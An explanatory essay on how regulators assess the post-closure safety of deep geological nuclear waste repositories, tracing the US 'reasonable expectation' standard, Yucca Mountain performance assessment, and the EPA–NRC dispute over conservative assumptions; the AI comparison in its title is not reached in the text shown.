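# Reasonable expectation and multiple lines of argument: how regulators judge the safety of sealed waste repositories, and whether the standard suits released AI models

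## What has to be shown before a radioactive waste repository is sealed?

A deep geological repository is a network of tunnels, usually several hundred metres underground, where a country puts its most dangerous radioactive waste with no plan to retrieve it. Most of this waste is spent reactor fuel and what remains after reprocessing it, and it stays hazardous for many thousands of years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety guide *Geological Disposal Facilities for Radioactive Waste* defines geological disposal as putting solid waste in a stable rock formation that will contain it and keep it away from the environment people live in. The guide does not rule out retrieval, but disposal differs from storage, where people plan to come back and do something further with the waste.

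Few repositories exist. The United States has run one since 1999, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in the salt beds of New Mexico, for plutonium-contaminated and similar waste from its weapons programme. In October 2026 Finland became the first country to grant an operating licence for a spent fuel repository. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), the waste company Posiva may place up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium there, in about 3,300 canisters. It expects to continue until the 2120s, then backfill and close the site. A third repository, at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, remains a proposal. The US Department of Energy (DOE) applied in 2008 for a licence to build it, and its application shows in unusual detail how an applicant argues that a sealed repository will be safe.

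### The barriers and the water

Once its tunnels are permanently sealed, a step called closure, a repository has to protect people without their help. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Post-Closure Safety Case for Geological Repositories* (2004) relies on passive barriers for this: the solid form of the waste, the engineered materials around it, and the surrounding rock. Designers mainly aim to contain and isolate the waste. Because they cannot guarantee complete containment for as long as the hazard lasts, they also aim to keep any eventual release from posing an unacceptable risk. An applicant therefore has to show that any leaks will be late enough and small enough to keep the risk acceptable.

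Each country designs its repository to suit its rock. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) describes iron and copper canisters in bedrock 400 to 450 metres down. *Yucca Mountain Project Performance Assessment Methodology* (Sevougian and Hansen, 2020), written for Sandia National Laboratories, which did much of the analysis for DOE, sets out the Yucca Mountain design. The tunnels would lie about 300 metres below the surface and 300 metres above the water table. They would hold some 11,000 waste packages, each about five metres long, with an outer shell of 2.5 centimetres of Alloy 22, a corrosion-resistant nickel alloy, over five centimetres of stainless steel. A free-standing titanium drip shield would cover the packages.

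The shield is there because water is the main way for radioactive material to get out. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) worried that water could corrode the packages, and that it could dissolve radionuclides (the radioactive forms of elements) and carry them away. At Yucca Mountain, the route would be roughly as follows. Some of the rain that falls on the mountain sinks into the rock before it can evaporate or be taken up by plants, and a little of that seeps into the tunnels. Over a very long time, the drip shields and packages corrode. If a package has only fine cracks, radionuclides diffuse out slowly, but if it has open holes, water flows through. The contaminated water then sinks to the water table and moves south until someone pumps it from a well.

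US rules require the applicant to calculate the radiation dose that a hypothetical adult, called the reasonably maximally exposed individual, would receive. This person lives about 18 kilometres south of the repository, just outside the controlled area, and drinks two litres of the well water a day.

### Why nobody can test a repository

Most safety engineering relies on trial and correction. In *A deep geological repository requires planning for two types of safety*, Nagra, the organisation planning Switzerland's repository, contrasts a repository with a nuclear power plant, where the fuel needs constant cooling and safety depends on active measures. People at a plant can watch, intervene and learn, but the builders of a repository cannot do so once it is sealed.

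Safety is hard to show because a repository has to last far longer than anyone can test it. Finland has spent a little more than 40 years preparing its repository, which is 0.4 per cent of 10,000 years, and the US limits for Yucca Mountain extend to one million years. Predictions of corrosion have to rely on laboratory experiments that are hundreds or thousands of times shorter than the period they are used to predict.

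Rare events make the mismatch worse. Sevougian and Hansen treat earthquakes as random events with a constant average rate. If earthquakes above a certain strength come λ times a year on average, the probability of at least one in T years is 1 − exp(−λT). At a rate of one in 10,000 years, a 50-year research programme has about a 0.5 per cent chance of observing such an earthquake. The chance of at least one rises to 63 per cent over 10,000 years, and over a million years one is practically certain.

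Monitoring and repair will also end at some point. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency does not object to governments monitoring a closed site for a while, but it advises against relying on this because future societies may lose the interest or the ability. It describes closure as the steps meant to remove the need for active control. If a leak were discovered after 5,000 years, it would be too late for the people who approved the design to learn from it.

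Geologists learn about deep rock largely by drilling, and a borehole samples only a narrow column. Drilling enough boreholes to map every fracture between the waste and the groundwater would give water new paths through the barrier. Applicants therefore infer most of what they claim about the rock from a small part of it.

### Calculation in place of a test

Regulators get a performance assessment instead of a test. This is a calculation of what could happen to the repository, how likely each course of events is, and what releases or doses would follow. The Yucca Mountain assessment had five steps, which the analysts repeated as data and models improved.

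The analysts began with a list of features (such as a waste container or a fracture in the rock), events (such as an earthquake) and processes (such as corrosion). The list had 374 entries, of which they kept 152 for the calculation. Under the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the licensing agency, they had to leave out anything with less than one chance in 100 million per year of occurring. They could also leave out more likely things that would not significantly change the results. The list could still miss something nobody had thought of. The analysts drew on other countries' lists to reduce that risk, though this would not reveal anything that all the programmes had missed.

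The analysts grouped possible futures into scenarios based on the surviving entries. Yucca Mountain had four classes of scenario. The nominal class has no disruptive events, but the climate changes, water moves and metal corrodes. The early-failure class adds waste packages or drip shields that fail prematurely. The igneous class adds molten rock entering the tunnels or erupting through them, and the seismic class adds earthquakes. The analysts treated human intrusion separately, as a single imagined borehole through a waste package.

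The analysts then turned to the models and the numbers to put in them, and separated two kinds of uncertainty. The date and strength of the next earthquake are matters of chance that no further measurement will settle. An alloy's corrosion rate has a fixed value, which people know imperfectly but could know better. For quantities of the second kind, the analysts used a range with probabilities attached instead of a single best guess, and they put about 40 of the most important through formal review.

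Sometimes more than one model fitted the evidence. The analysts considered over 60 alternative models and generally chose the more conservative one, which made the calculated harm larger. For instance, metal corrosion tends to slow over time, but they assumed that the packages would corrode at a constant rate.

Then they ran the whole model many times. The computer drew 300 sets of values from the ranges. For each set *e*, the analysts averaged over the chance events, such as earthquakes at different dates, and got a curve of expected yearly dose against time, D(t | e). Averaging the 300 curves gave the figure for comparison with the limit:

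D(t) = (1/300) × [D(t | e₁) + D(t | e₂) + … + D(t | e₃₀₀)]

The spread between the curves can also be used to identify which unknowns matter. In a regression on rank order, the frequency of igneous events and the way Alloy 22's corrosion rate depends on temperature together accounted for 46 per cent of the variation between runs at 500,000 years. The analysts also repeated the sampling with different random numbers to see whether the averages held steady, which is a useful check on the arithmetic but not on whether the models are right.

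The estimated dose depends partly on the analysts' choices. In a separate exercise, they removed a set of important conservative assumptions, and the average dose fell by more than a factor of ten at 10,000 years and by a factor of two at one million years. They took this as evidence that the assumptions had not hidden any risk. It also means that the official curve is not an ordinary forecast, since the analysts deliberately biased it towards higher doses.

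### The limit, and how small it is

The fifth step is to compare the dose with a legal limit. Dose is a measure of radiation received, weighted for the harm it does to different parts of the body. US agencies measure it in millirem and most other countries in millisieverts; 100 millirem make 1 millisievert. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the limits. Its *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* allows the exposed individual near Yucca Mountain 15 millirem (0.15 millisievert) a year for the first 10,000 years after disposal, and 100 millirem (1 millisievert) a year from then until one million years.

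These are small doses. The average US resident receives about 310 millirem (3.1 millisieverts) a year from natural sources, mostly radon, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Biological Effects of Radiation*, so the earlier limit is about a twentieth of natural background. A chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem, according to the NRC's *Doses in Our Daily Lives*. The later limit is 100 millirem a year above background, the same as the NRC's limit on the dose a member of the public may receive from an ordinary licensee.

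Regulators assume that any dose of radiation carries some risk and that the risk grows in proportion to the dose, a model the NRC calls conservative. Nobody has firmly linked cancer to doses below about 10,000 millirem, however. A doctor living beside the well in the year 9000 therefore could not tell from the neighbours' health whether the repository was keeping to 15 millirem. People with working instruments could measure the water, but the rules do not rely on anyone having them. The regulator has to decide now, and so judges compliance by calculation.

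### Who decides, and when

Under the US Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, EPA sets the health and safety standards, the NRC licenses and regulates the repository, and DOE applies for the licence and has to make the case for it (Congressional Research Service, *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*). A 1992 law obliged the NRC to follow EPA's standards for Yucca Mountain, so when the NRC (2001) issued its own rules for the site, it adopted separate groundwater limits that its staff had thought unnecessary.

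For WIPP, by contrast, Congress required EPA itself to certify that the site complies, and to recertify it periodically until it closes. EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification* lists a first certification in 1998 and four renewals, the latest in May 2022. A performance assessment is a central requirement each time. The next application was due by 26 November 2026, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that DOE now expects the site to close in about 2083.

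Three international bodies issue guidance that national regulators draw on. The IAEA publishes safety standards for disposal. The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD, brings together developers and regulators from its member countries to work out good practice. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends how to measure and limit dose. Each state makes its own binding decisions. In Finland, Posiva applied for a licence in December 2021. The radiation safety authority, STUK, began reviewing the application in May 2022 and approved it in August 2026, and the government then granted the licence. STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years supervising and assessing the project since 2000.

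Approval also comes in stages. Posiva cannot begin disposal until STUK has inspected the plant, and within ten years it must submit an updated justification of long-term safety. While a repository is open, its owners can keep measuring, revise the design, and take waste back out if necessary. These options shrink as the tunnels fill, and closure is meant to end the need for them. A regulator that agrees to closure gives up the usual remedy of noticing and correcting a mistaken approval.

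Waiting for proof would not avoid the problem, because the waste already exists. Finland's spent fuel, for example, sits in interim storage at its power plants. Nagra argues that nobody can ensure safety at the surface for hundreds of thousands of years, given wars and the collapse of states. Nagra is not neutral, since it has a repository to build, but its point is hard to dispute over that length of time. A regulator may reasonably ask for a few more decades of storage, which might well produce better data on corrosion or groundwater but cannot provide a 10,000-year test. US law uses a standard called "reasonable expectation", and international guidance uses a "safety case", an organised body of evidence and argument. Under either, somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough when proof is impossible.

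## What does "reasonable expectation" mean in US law, and where did it come from?

Under US rules, an applicant has to give the regulator a "reasonable expectation" that a sealed repository will stay within its limits. EPA introduced the phrase in 1985, in a general standard for spent fuel, high-level waste and waste contaminated with elements heavier than uranium (Part 191 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 40 CFR 191). Most people now meet the phrase in discussions of Yucca Mountain, but DOE was still comparing sites when EPA issued the standard. DOE had named nine possible sites in six states in 1983, according to *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), a ruling on the standard by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. Congress did not settle on Yucca Mountain alone until December 1987.

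### The 1985 standard

The main requirement of Part 191 limits how much radioactivity may escape from a repository over 10,000 years. Under Section 191.13(b), the applicant must establish a reasonable expectation that the repository will meet this limit, based on the record before the agency that applies the standard. The section does not require a performance assessment to give complete assurance, because such a long period makes large uncertainties inevitable and rules out the kind of proof people expect over much shorter periods.

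EPA explained in the Federal Register (1985) that unequivocal numerical proof was neither necessary nor likely. The agencies applying the rule would have to accept much larger uncertainties than in a short-term estimate, and might have to use judgment where they could not get a reliable number. EPA avoided the NRC's usual phrase, "reasonable assurance", because people had come to associate it with a level of confidence that might not suit such long-term projections.

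The record is the body of evidence, analysis and objections on which an agency makes its decision. EPA told commenters on the draft that it wanted an expectation "based upon practically obtainable information and analysis". The regulator therefore bases its judgment on what investigators can find out now. Relying on a record also lets a court review the decision within the lifetimes of the people who made it. But a record can be thin, and the phrase does not specify how good the evidence must be.

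Besides requiring a "reasonable expectation", EPA added six "assurance requirements" because it thought there might be major gaps in people's knowledge, however promising the calculations looked. For example, an applicant could not count on guards or maintenance to isolate the waste for more than 100 years after disposal, and had to use both natural and engineered barriers in case one type did worse than expected. The NRC objected that these requirements went beyond EPA's authority. The two agencies agreed that EPA would apply them only to sites the NRC does not regulate, and that the NRC would put their substance into its own rules.

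EPA also expected to learn from using the standard, and would consider changing the rule if repositories that clearly isolated waste well could not reasonably be shown to comply. That seems sensible, since nobody had ever used projections over thousands of years to decide compliance with an environmental regulation. But regulators would need some other way to recognise a good repository.

### Minnesota's challenge

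Several states and environmental groups challenged the standard in court, and Minnesota objected to the reasonable expectation clause in particular. It argued that the clause did not ensure the public would be protected, because it left the agencies discretion in deciding whether a repository would comply.

The First Circuit rejected the argument, reasoning that it would have been irrational for EPA to demand absolute proof because such proof was impossible. The judges added that any absolute proof an applicant claimed to have would be of questionable truth, and so of little value to the agencies. They accepted that the clause would leave some discretion, but did not think this made it arbitrary, since the state of scientific knowledge made such imprecision unavoidable. They also deferred to EPA's expertise on a question they considered to be at the frontiers of science.

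If nobody can supply proof, the law should not require it. But EPA could have picked a more demanding standard that still stopped short of proof, or defined "reasonable expectation" more tightly. The court had to decide only whether EPA's choice was rational, and it found that it was. It did not have to compare that choice with the alternatives.

Another part of the judgment gives some idea of how a record can limit an agency's discretion. EPA had limited the dose to individuals for only the first 1,000 years after disposal. The judges found that EPA had defended this period by discussing the risk to whole populations, although the limit was meant to protect individuals. They held the period arbitrary on the record before them, but allowed that EPA might be able to justify it with a better explanation. The court was reviewing a rule, not a licence, but a court could ask similar questions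 about a decision to license a repository.

The court also faulted the groundwater limits because EPA had adopted them without giving the public a proper chance to comment. It then vacated all the disposal standards, including the reasonable expectation clause it had just upheld. Congress restored most of them in the 1992 WIPP Land Withdrawal Act, and EPA replaced the rest in 1993.

### Two repositories, two sets of rules

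The 1992 act also exempted Yucca Mountain from Part 191, and another law that year required EPA to write a separate standard for the site. WIPP stayed under Part 191. In 1996 EPA added Part 194, which sets the criteria for certifying and recertifying that WIPP meets the Part 191 disposal standards. EPA applies the reasonable expectation test in those decisions because the test is part of Part 191.

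The phrase evidently needed explaining. NRC's *Workshop Notes* on a later draft of Part 191 mention new guidance on "what reasonable expectation is not". EPA defined the term positively in section 197.14 of its Yucca Mountain standard, issued in June 2001. A reasonable expectation exists if the full record satisfies the NRC that the repository will comply. The preceding section requires DOE to demonstrate to the NRC a reasonable expectation of compliance before the NRC may issue a licence.

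In November 2001 the NRC issued its own licensing rules for the site, *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Geologic Repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, known as Part 63. Section 63.304, *Reasonable expectation*, repeats EPA's definition almost word for word. Nevada challenged the NRC's use of the standard, and the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2004.

The opening words of the definition describe the regulator's state of mind but not what should produce it, so the two agencies listed four characteristics of a reasonable expectation.

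### The four characteristics

**The agencies accept less than absolute proof** because, for disposal, absolute proof is impossible to attain. The outer shell of a Yucca Mountain waste package, for example, is 2.5 centimetres of Alloy 22. To last a million years while corroding evenly from the outside, it would have to lose less than 25 nanometres a year on average. At that rate, a sample would lose 250 nanometres in a ten-year laboratory test, and DOE would have to extrapolate from there. The NRC could accept the extrapolation if the measurements and the chemistry supported it, and could not reject it merely because nobody had watched a package for a million years. But "less than absolute proof" covers everything from near certainty to a guess, so the phrase alone does little to set the level of evidence.

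The regulator has to account for the inherently greater uncertainty in long-term projections of how the repository will perform. For instance, the geological record around Yucca Mountain goes back thousands to millions of years, but geologists have to interpret it and may disagree about how often earthquakes or eruptions occur. A wide range of plausible rates would not by itself disqualify the application.

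Under NRC section 63.114, DOE still has to justify the ranges it uses for the first 10,000 years and consider other models that fit the data. The NRC also requires several barriers, both natural and engineered, because people have little experience of how complex engineered structures perform for more than a few hundred years, apart from a few archaeological and natural examples.

**Analysts may not exclude an important quantity simply because they cannot measure it precisely.** Sorption, the tendency of some radionuclides to stick to rock as water carries them along, slows their escape, but its strength varies from place to place. Setting it to zero would simplify the calculation and raise the calculated dose. Fast flow through fractures is also hard to measure, and leaving it out would lower the calculated dose. The definition allows neither omission when the effect is important and imprecision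 is the only reason for leaving it out.

The NRC made a partial exception for people drilling into the repository. It concluded that there was no basis in history or geology for estimating the probability of human intrusion hundreds or thousands of years from now, so DOE had to assume in a separate analysis that intrusion happens and calculate the dose. DOE may also exclude very unlikely events, but the reason is their rarity, not the difficulty of quantifying them.

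Performance assessments should focus on the full range of defensible and reasonable values, "rather than only upon extreme physical situations and parameter values". Suppose an analyst chooses values for seepage, corrosion and sorption that each have only a 5 per cent chance of being worse in reality. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are really that bad is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. A calculation based only on that combination would not show how the repository would probably behave.

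Because the definition includes the word "only", extreme values can remain in the range if they are defensible, and the NRC explicitly allows DOE to use bounding values if it gives a technical basis for them. DOE analysts could therefore still make conservative assumptions, such as a corrosion rate that never slows. Under the definition, their main effort should go into the full range, but it does not specify how much conservatism is too much.

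### Before and after closure

The NRC uses both standards at Yucca Mountain. Under section 63.31, it may authorise construction only if it finds reasonable assurance that DOE can receive and hold the waste there without unreasonable risk to the public. It must also find a reasonable expectation that DOE can dispose of the waste without such a risk. The commissioners make both findings in the same decision, before DOE builds anything, so the choice of standard depends on the period being judged.

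The definitions in Part 63 apply the same division to equipment. Systems that make it safe to handle and store the waste, which would include a crane that lifts waste packages, must provide reasonable assurance. Barriers that isolate the waste after disposal, which would include a drip shield, must provide a reasonable expectation. Under Section 63.101, the NRC does not expect complete assurance for the period after closure and may supplement the calculations with qualitative judgments, for example about how diverse the barriers are.

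EPA had made a similar distinction in 1985. According to the First Circuit, EPA required reasonable assurance for managing and storing waste, and a reasonable expectation for disposal. But in one passage the court used "reasonable assurance" to describe a disposal limit.

The division is practical, because nobody can count on the protections available before closure once the site is closed. Before closure, DOE has to consider radiation alarms, emergency power and ways to evacuate staff. It also has to design the site so that it could start retrieving any or all of the waste at any time up to 50 years after it begins putting waste in, unless the NRC sets another period.

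The analysis after closure is stricter in at least one respect, however, because DOE has to consider rarer events. Before closure, DOE can set aside accident sequences with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring while the repository is open, or roughly one in a million per year if it stayed open for 100 years. After closure, the NRC's cut-off is one in 100 million per year, about a hundred times lower.

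### The rules in late 2026

The reasonable expectation standard appears to remain in force for both sites. Section 63.31 of the NRC's rules still contained both findings as of 16 July 2026. CustomsMobile's *What is a reasonable expectation?*, a copy of EPA's definition checked against the federal code on 13 February 2026, still contained all of section 197.14. WIPP remains subject to Parts 191 and 194, and there is no sign that EPA has proposed amending either part or the Yucca Mountain standard.

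The NRC is rewriting many of its other regulations under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed about 30 rulemakings as of 1 September, and none of their titles mentioned a high-level waste repository. The closest was a proposal on low-level waste, which would amend Part 61, a different set of rules (Nuclear News, *NRC to issue new Part 61 rules for low-level waste disposal*, 2026).

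Rulemakings with general titles can affect Part 63. In December 2025, one added an expiry date to section 63.5. Under that section, only a formal written interpretation of Part 63 by the NRC's general counsel binds the agency, unless the commissioners authorise someone else to give one. The section will lapse on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC extends it. If it lapses, the definition of reasonable expectation will remain, but it will be less clear whose interpretation of it is binding.

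The NRC has also dropped a 2007 proposal on repository security and a later plan for rules on whether staff were fit for duty, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026). Neither concerned the evidence for safety after closure.

A proposal on radiation protection could matter more, at least while a repository is open. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to eliminate a principle used for 50 years to minimise people's exposure, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026). The repository's operating area has to meet the NRC's general radiation rules, so a change to those rules could affect it, but the dose limits after closure come from a separate EPA standard.

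Congress could make a larger difference by abandoning the site. *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026) reported that the Trump administration wanted to change the law so that DOE could work with states willing to store waste and stop treating Yucca Mountain as the country's sole repository. A week later, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026) reported that Nevada's senators planned to introduce a bill to block the site permanently.

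The 2001 definitions apply only to Yucca Mountain. Unless the agencies wrote new rules, a high-level waste repository elsewhere would come under EPA's general standard, which has the 1985 wording on reasonable expectation. It would also come under the NRC's older Part 60, which still uses "reasonable assurance" for the period after closure.

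## Why did the NRC give up reasonable assurance for the period after closure?

In 1999 the NRC and EPA proposed different standards of proof for the repository at Yucca Mountain. The NRC's draft licensing rules, published in February, required "reasonable assurance", its usual term for reactors, both before and after closure. EPA's *Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (1999), its draft health standard, followed in August and used "reasonable expectation". Each agency objected to the other's choice. In its final rules of November 2001, the NRC adopted EPA's term for the period after closure but denied that its own term had ever meant what EPA feared.

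EPA feared that habits from reactor licensing would lead DOE to calculate the worst case and treat it as the expected one. EPA makes this argument most fully in chapter 5 of its *Evaluation of Potential Economic Impacts of 40 CFR Part 197* (2001), a document written mainly to show that the health standard would not make the repository more expensive.

### What a regulator can check in a reactor

The NRC can ask for measured evidence on every factor that matters to a reactor's safety, and expect to get it. When engineers test many samples of an alloy to see when it fractures, the results cluster closely around an average. Inspectors can check a reactor's welds, construction quality and staff training. The reactor then runs for about 40 years, during which its operator can check the parts against the predictions and repair them. Earthquakes are the only natural hazard the NRC has to project,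 and only for some decades ahead.

A repository offers much less to measure. Groundwater near Yucca Mountain flows mainly through fractures, which vary in width, length and how they connect, so two wells a short distance apart can yield very different amounts of water. More tests would describe this variation better but would not remove it. Earth movements may also widen or rearrange the fractures over thousands of years, so even a perfect map of them could become outdated. These changes could make the repository more or less safe.

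If the regulator still demands high confidence in every input, an analyst who cannot measure how much water will drip onto a waste package can pick a value so bad that nobody could call it optimistic. The analyst can also leave out a process that would help contain the waste but is hard to measure. Both choices are easy to defend at a licensing hearing, but after dozens of them, the calculation describes a repository worse than anyone expects the real one to be.

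EPA found an omission of this kind in DOE's work. Water that enters a breached package may take a long time to reach the fuel, and it may mix with other water before it leaves. DOE's analysts studied these effects but left them out of the main calculation because they could not justify specific values for them. EPA thought including them could have cut the calculated dose at 10,000 years by a factor of 10 to 100.

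### Water that arrived within 50 years

EPA also did not want analysts to ignore unfavourable evidence about the site, and it used chlorine-36 as an example. Nuclear weapons tests spread this radioactive form of chlorine through the atmosphere in the mid-twentieth century. Investigators later found it in an exploratory tunnel at the depth of the planned repository, which meant that some rainwater had travelled down through the mountain in about 50 years. But they found it in only a small fraction of their samples, and could link those samples to well-known fractures.

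EPA concluded that a model should send a relatively small share of the water down fast paths and the rest through the bulk of the rock, because only some of the samples contained the chlorine that indicated fast flow. If 5 per cent of the water took fast paths, a model that sent all of it that way would overstate the early flow twentyfold.

Drawing random values from a range, as DOE did, does not prevent this kind of error. EPA acknowledged that the NRC had moved a long way from its reactor methods by adopting probabilistic calculations. But those calculations deal with uncertainty in a model's inputs. If analysts build a model in which all water moves fast, every run will contain the same exaggeration, however carefully they choose the ranges.

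### The conservative assumptions of 1998

EPA tried to estimate how much such choices had inflated the doses in DOE's 1998 viability assessment, an early study of whether the site could work. Several concerned spent fuel rods, which are metal tubes filled with uranium fuel. Most of the tubes are made of Zircaloy, a zirconium alloy, and fewer than one per cent of the fuel assemblies have stainless-steel tubes.

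| What DOE's analysts assumed | What EPA thought more realistic | EPA's factor |
|---|---|---|
| A waste package is as wide as its tunnel, so all the water that seeps in lands on it | The package is about a third as wide as the tunnel | 3 |
| Crevice corrosion eats through the Alloy 22 layer quickly | The alloy corrodes at the general rate, 25 times slower | 25 |
| Stainless-steel rods are in every package and fail as soon as water enters | DOE could pack these rods together in about 1 per cent of the packages | About 10 |
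| 0.1 per cent of Zircaloy rods have already failed when they go underground | 0.01 to 0.05 per cent have failed | 5 to 10 |
| Water reaches all the fuel in a failed rod | Most failed rods have only small hairline cracks | 100 to 1,000 |

Multiplying all five factors gives between 375,000 and 7.5 million. EPA claimed a much smaller effect, saying that many of the assumptions had understated the repository's performance by "at least three to four orders of magnitude", or a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. It did not explain how it got this figure from the five factors, but there are good reasons not to multiply them all.

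Two factors multiply only if they act on the same release. The two Zircaloy factors do, because one reflects how many rods have failed and the other reflects how much fuel each failed rod exposes. Their product is between 500 and 10,000, which is already close to EPA's total.

The stainless-steel rods are separate from the Zircaloy rods, so their releases add. Suppose the stainless-steel rods release 90 units and the Zircaloy rods 10. Cutting the stainless-steel release by a factor of 10 and the Zircaloy release by a factor of 1,000 leaves 9.01 units out of 100. The total falls by a factor of about 11, not the 10,000 that multiplying the two factors would give.

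The factors for water and corrosion overlap in another way. In the 1998 assessment, 17 packages corroded through within 10,000 years, in addition to one that the analysts assumed was defective from the start. In its economic document, EPA attributed these 17 failures to crevice corrosion. In its response to public comments, EPA linked them to the overestimate of water. Both explanations can be right, but correcting either assumption might prevent some of the same failures. Making both corrections would then prevent fewer failures than the sum of their separate effects.

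Slower corrosion also affects the timing of a release more than its size. A wall that lasts 4,000 years at the faster rate would last 100,000 at the slower one. Its failure would then add nothing to the dose in the first 10,000 years, but the highest dose after that might hardly change.

Some of EPA's individual factors are also doubtful. If 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of Zircaloy rods have failed, an assumption of 0.1 per cent is too high by a factor of 2 to 10, not EPA's 5 to 10. Packing the stainless-steel rods together would make releases from them rarer but larger, so the average release would be the same if packages fail at random. EPA's total is best read as a rough judgment, based mostly on the evidence about hairline cracks, that the estimated doses were much too high.

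Even with these assumptions, the average calculated dose at 10,000 years was 0.10 millirem a year, or 1/150 of the limit of 15. EPA was more worried about how the assumptions affected the design. By 2001 DOE had added the drip shields and moved the Alloy 22 to the outside of the package, which removed the cause of the crevice corrosion. The new design added about $0.8 billion to a remaining programme cost of nearly $22 billion. EPA thought this could be worth the money, because studying the rock for longer might have cost more and settled less. But it also suggested that moving the alloy and treating early package failures more realistically might have been enough.

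### How caution can hide a barrier

A conservative assumption about one part of a repository can make another part look useless. DOE's next assessment, which supported its recommendation of the site, included tests that gave one barrier very poor properties and left the others unchanged. When analysts made the drip shields corrode much faster, the calculated dose hardly changed.

EPA attributed the shields' small effect to the way the analysts had modelled the waste package, not to the shields themselves. The analysts had assumed that radionuclides would diffuse out of a breached package even without much water nearby. Shields work by keeping water away, so they could make little difference to the calculated releases.

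This effect can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose the analysts assume that diffusion releases 100 units a year from a dry package and that dripping water would add 5. Losing the shield then raises the release by 5 per cent, from 100 to 105. If diffusion really releases only 1 unit, losing the shield raises the release from 1 to 6. The shield prevents 5 units of release a year in both cases, but the first calculation would give a designer who wanted to save money a reason to remove it.

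EPA saw the same problem in the treatment of volcanoes. Volcanic activity was the only source of dose in the first 10,000 years of this assessment, and the analysts found that its probability affected the result far more than anything else they varied. But they had already assumed that magma would destroy the packages it reached and turn the waste into a fine, easily scattered powder, so little else could make the result much worse. EPA thought a more realistic model of how magma interacts with the metal packages might cut the release by orders of magnitude or eliminate it.

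Comparing the doses calculated with good and poor values for the same barrier can reveal this kind of bias. The dose rose by a factor of 5 to 10 when the analysts gave the rock between the repository and the water table poor properties, but fell by many orders of magnitude when they gave it good ones. The main calculation was therefore near the pessimistic end for that barrier.

### The case for caution

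EPA's 1999 draft had described reasonable expectation as "less stringent" than the standard the NRC used for reactors, and several commenters objected. One thought it defied common sense to apply a looser standard to the facility with more uncertainty. Another argued that the NRC should reject the application if estimates of the highest dose ranged over five orders of magnitude around the limit. Others wanted DOE to prepare for the worst-case exposure, or to compare the limit with a 99 per cent upper confidence bound.

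There is a serious argument for these requests. A model may be wrong in ways nobody has noticed, and nobody can count on being able to correct the repository after closure. Pessimistic inputs leave a margin that may absorb some of the error. If a calculation uses only the expected values, its only margin is any gap between its result and the limit.

The history of Yucca Mountain gives this argument some support. In 1988 DOE expected no more than 1 millimetre of water a year to sink into the mountain, and expected groundwater to take 9,000 to 80,000 years to reach the environment outside the site. By 1998 it had raised the first estimate to 8 to 40 millimetres a year, and it knew of fast paths through the rock above the water table that water could travel in as little as 50 years. DOE lowered the estimate to 0.4 to 12 millimetres in 2001, but its best judgment in 1988 had still been far too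 favourable to the site.

"Realistic" inputs can also favour the applicant. DOE wanted the licence, built the models and chose most of the numbers. All five corrections on EPA's list lower the calculated dose, and an applicant has much more reason to look for further corrections that lower it than for ones that raise it.

Regulators can also be too optimistic. EPA estimated how much the water inside a breached package would dilute the waste. It divided the empty space in the package, 3,000 litres, by a flow of 6 to 400 litres a year, and called the result a dilution factor of about 7 to 500. But litres divided by litres per year gives years, so the result is the average time that water stays in the package, which is a delay. If the fuel keeps releasing radionuclides at a steady rate, the water leaving the package eventually carries them out at the same rate, however much space there is inside.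 An analyst who relied on this dilution factor would have understated the dose.

### EPA's reply

EPA said that commenters had misunderstood "less stringent". It had meant that nobody could confirm predictions about a repository by observing it, as they could for a reactor, and that reasonable assurance, if applied sensibly to a repository, would be less stringent in the same sense. EPA left the phrase out of the final definition. It denied that its standard permitted weaker science and said, for example, that DOE should not use experts' estimates to save time or money where it could reasonably do field or laboratory work.

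EPA also argued that pessimistic assumptions are not always safe. Analysts often run a "bounding" calculation, meant to be worse than anything that could really happen, but if they do not understand the system well enough, the real result may be worse than the calculated one. Pessimistic assumptions can also distract them from a real weakness. In the 1998 assessment, one package failed because of a manufacturing defect and 17 failed from corrosion. EPA pointed out that if the assessment had assumed less water, fewer packages would have failed from corrosion, the defect would have stood out, and designers could have dealt with it.

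EPA also thought a search for the worst case would have no clear stopping point, since an analyst can always imagine something worse. It preferred to compare the limit with the average dose, which already gives weight to rare, high results. It wanted DOE to label its expected, conservative and worst-case calculations so that the NRC could tell them apart.

This is a good answer to careless pessimism, but it is less convincing about unnoticed errors, because EPA itself relied on the margin hidden by DOE's pessimistic assumptions. EPA argued that a realistic calculation would give results orders of magnitude better than DOE's, and that this difference would more than make up for the uncertainties in the assessment. If DOE replaced its pessimistic assumptions and took credit for the better result, it would use up that margin. Keeping both calculations, clearly labelled, avoids this.

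EPA was also somewhat inconsistent about what it wanted. In its response to comments, it denied in one chapter that reasonable expectation required less rigorous proof, but wrote in another that reasonable assurance "requires a much higher burden of proof" and might be impossible to apply successfully at Yucca Mountain.

### The NRC's decision

The NRC objected to EPA's draft, saying that judging whether DOE had complied was the NRC's own job and that it had used reasonable assurance for many years with the Supreme Court's approval. It also said that EPA had misdescribed the term. EPA had written that analysts using reasonable assurance more commonly focused on the "tails of the distributions", meaning the extreme values. The NRC replied that it looked at expected doses, citing its policy on probabilistic methods and its own draft rules.

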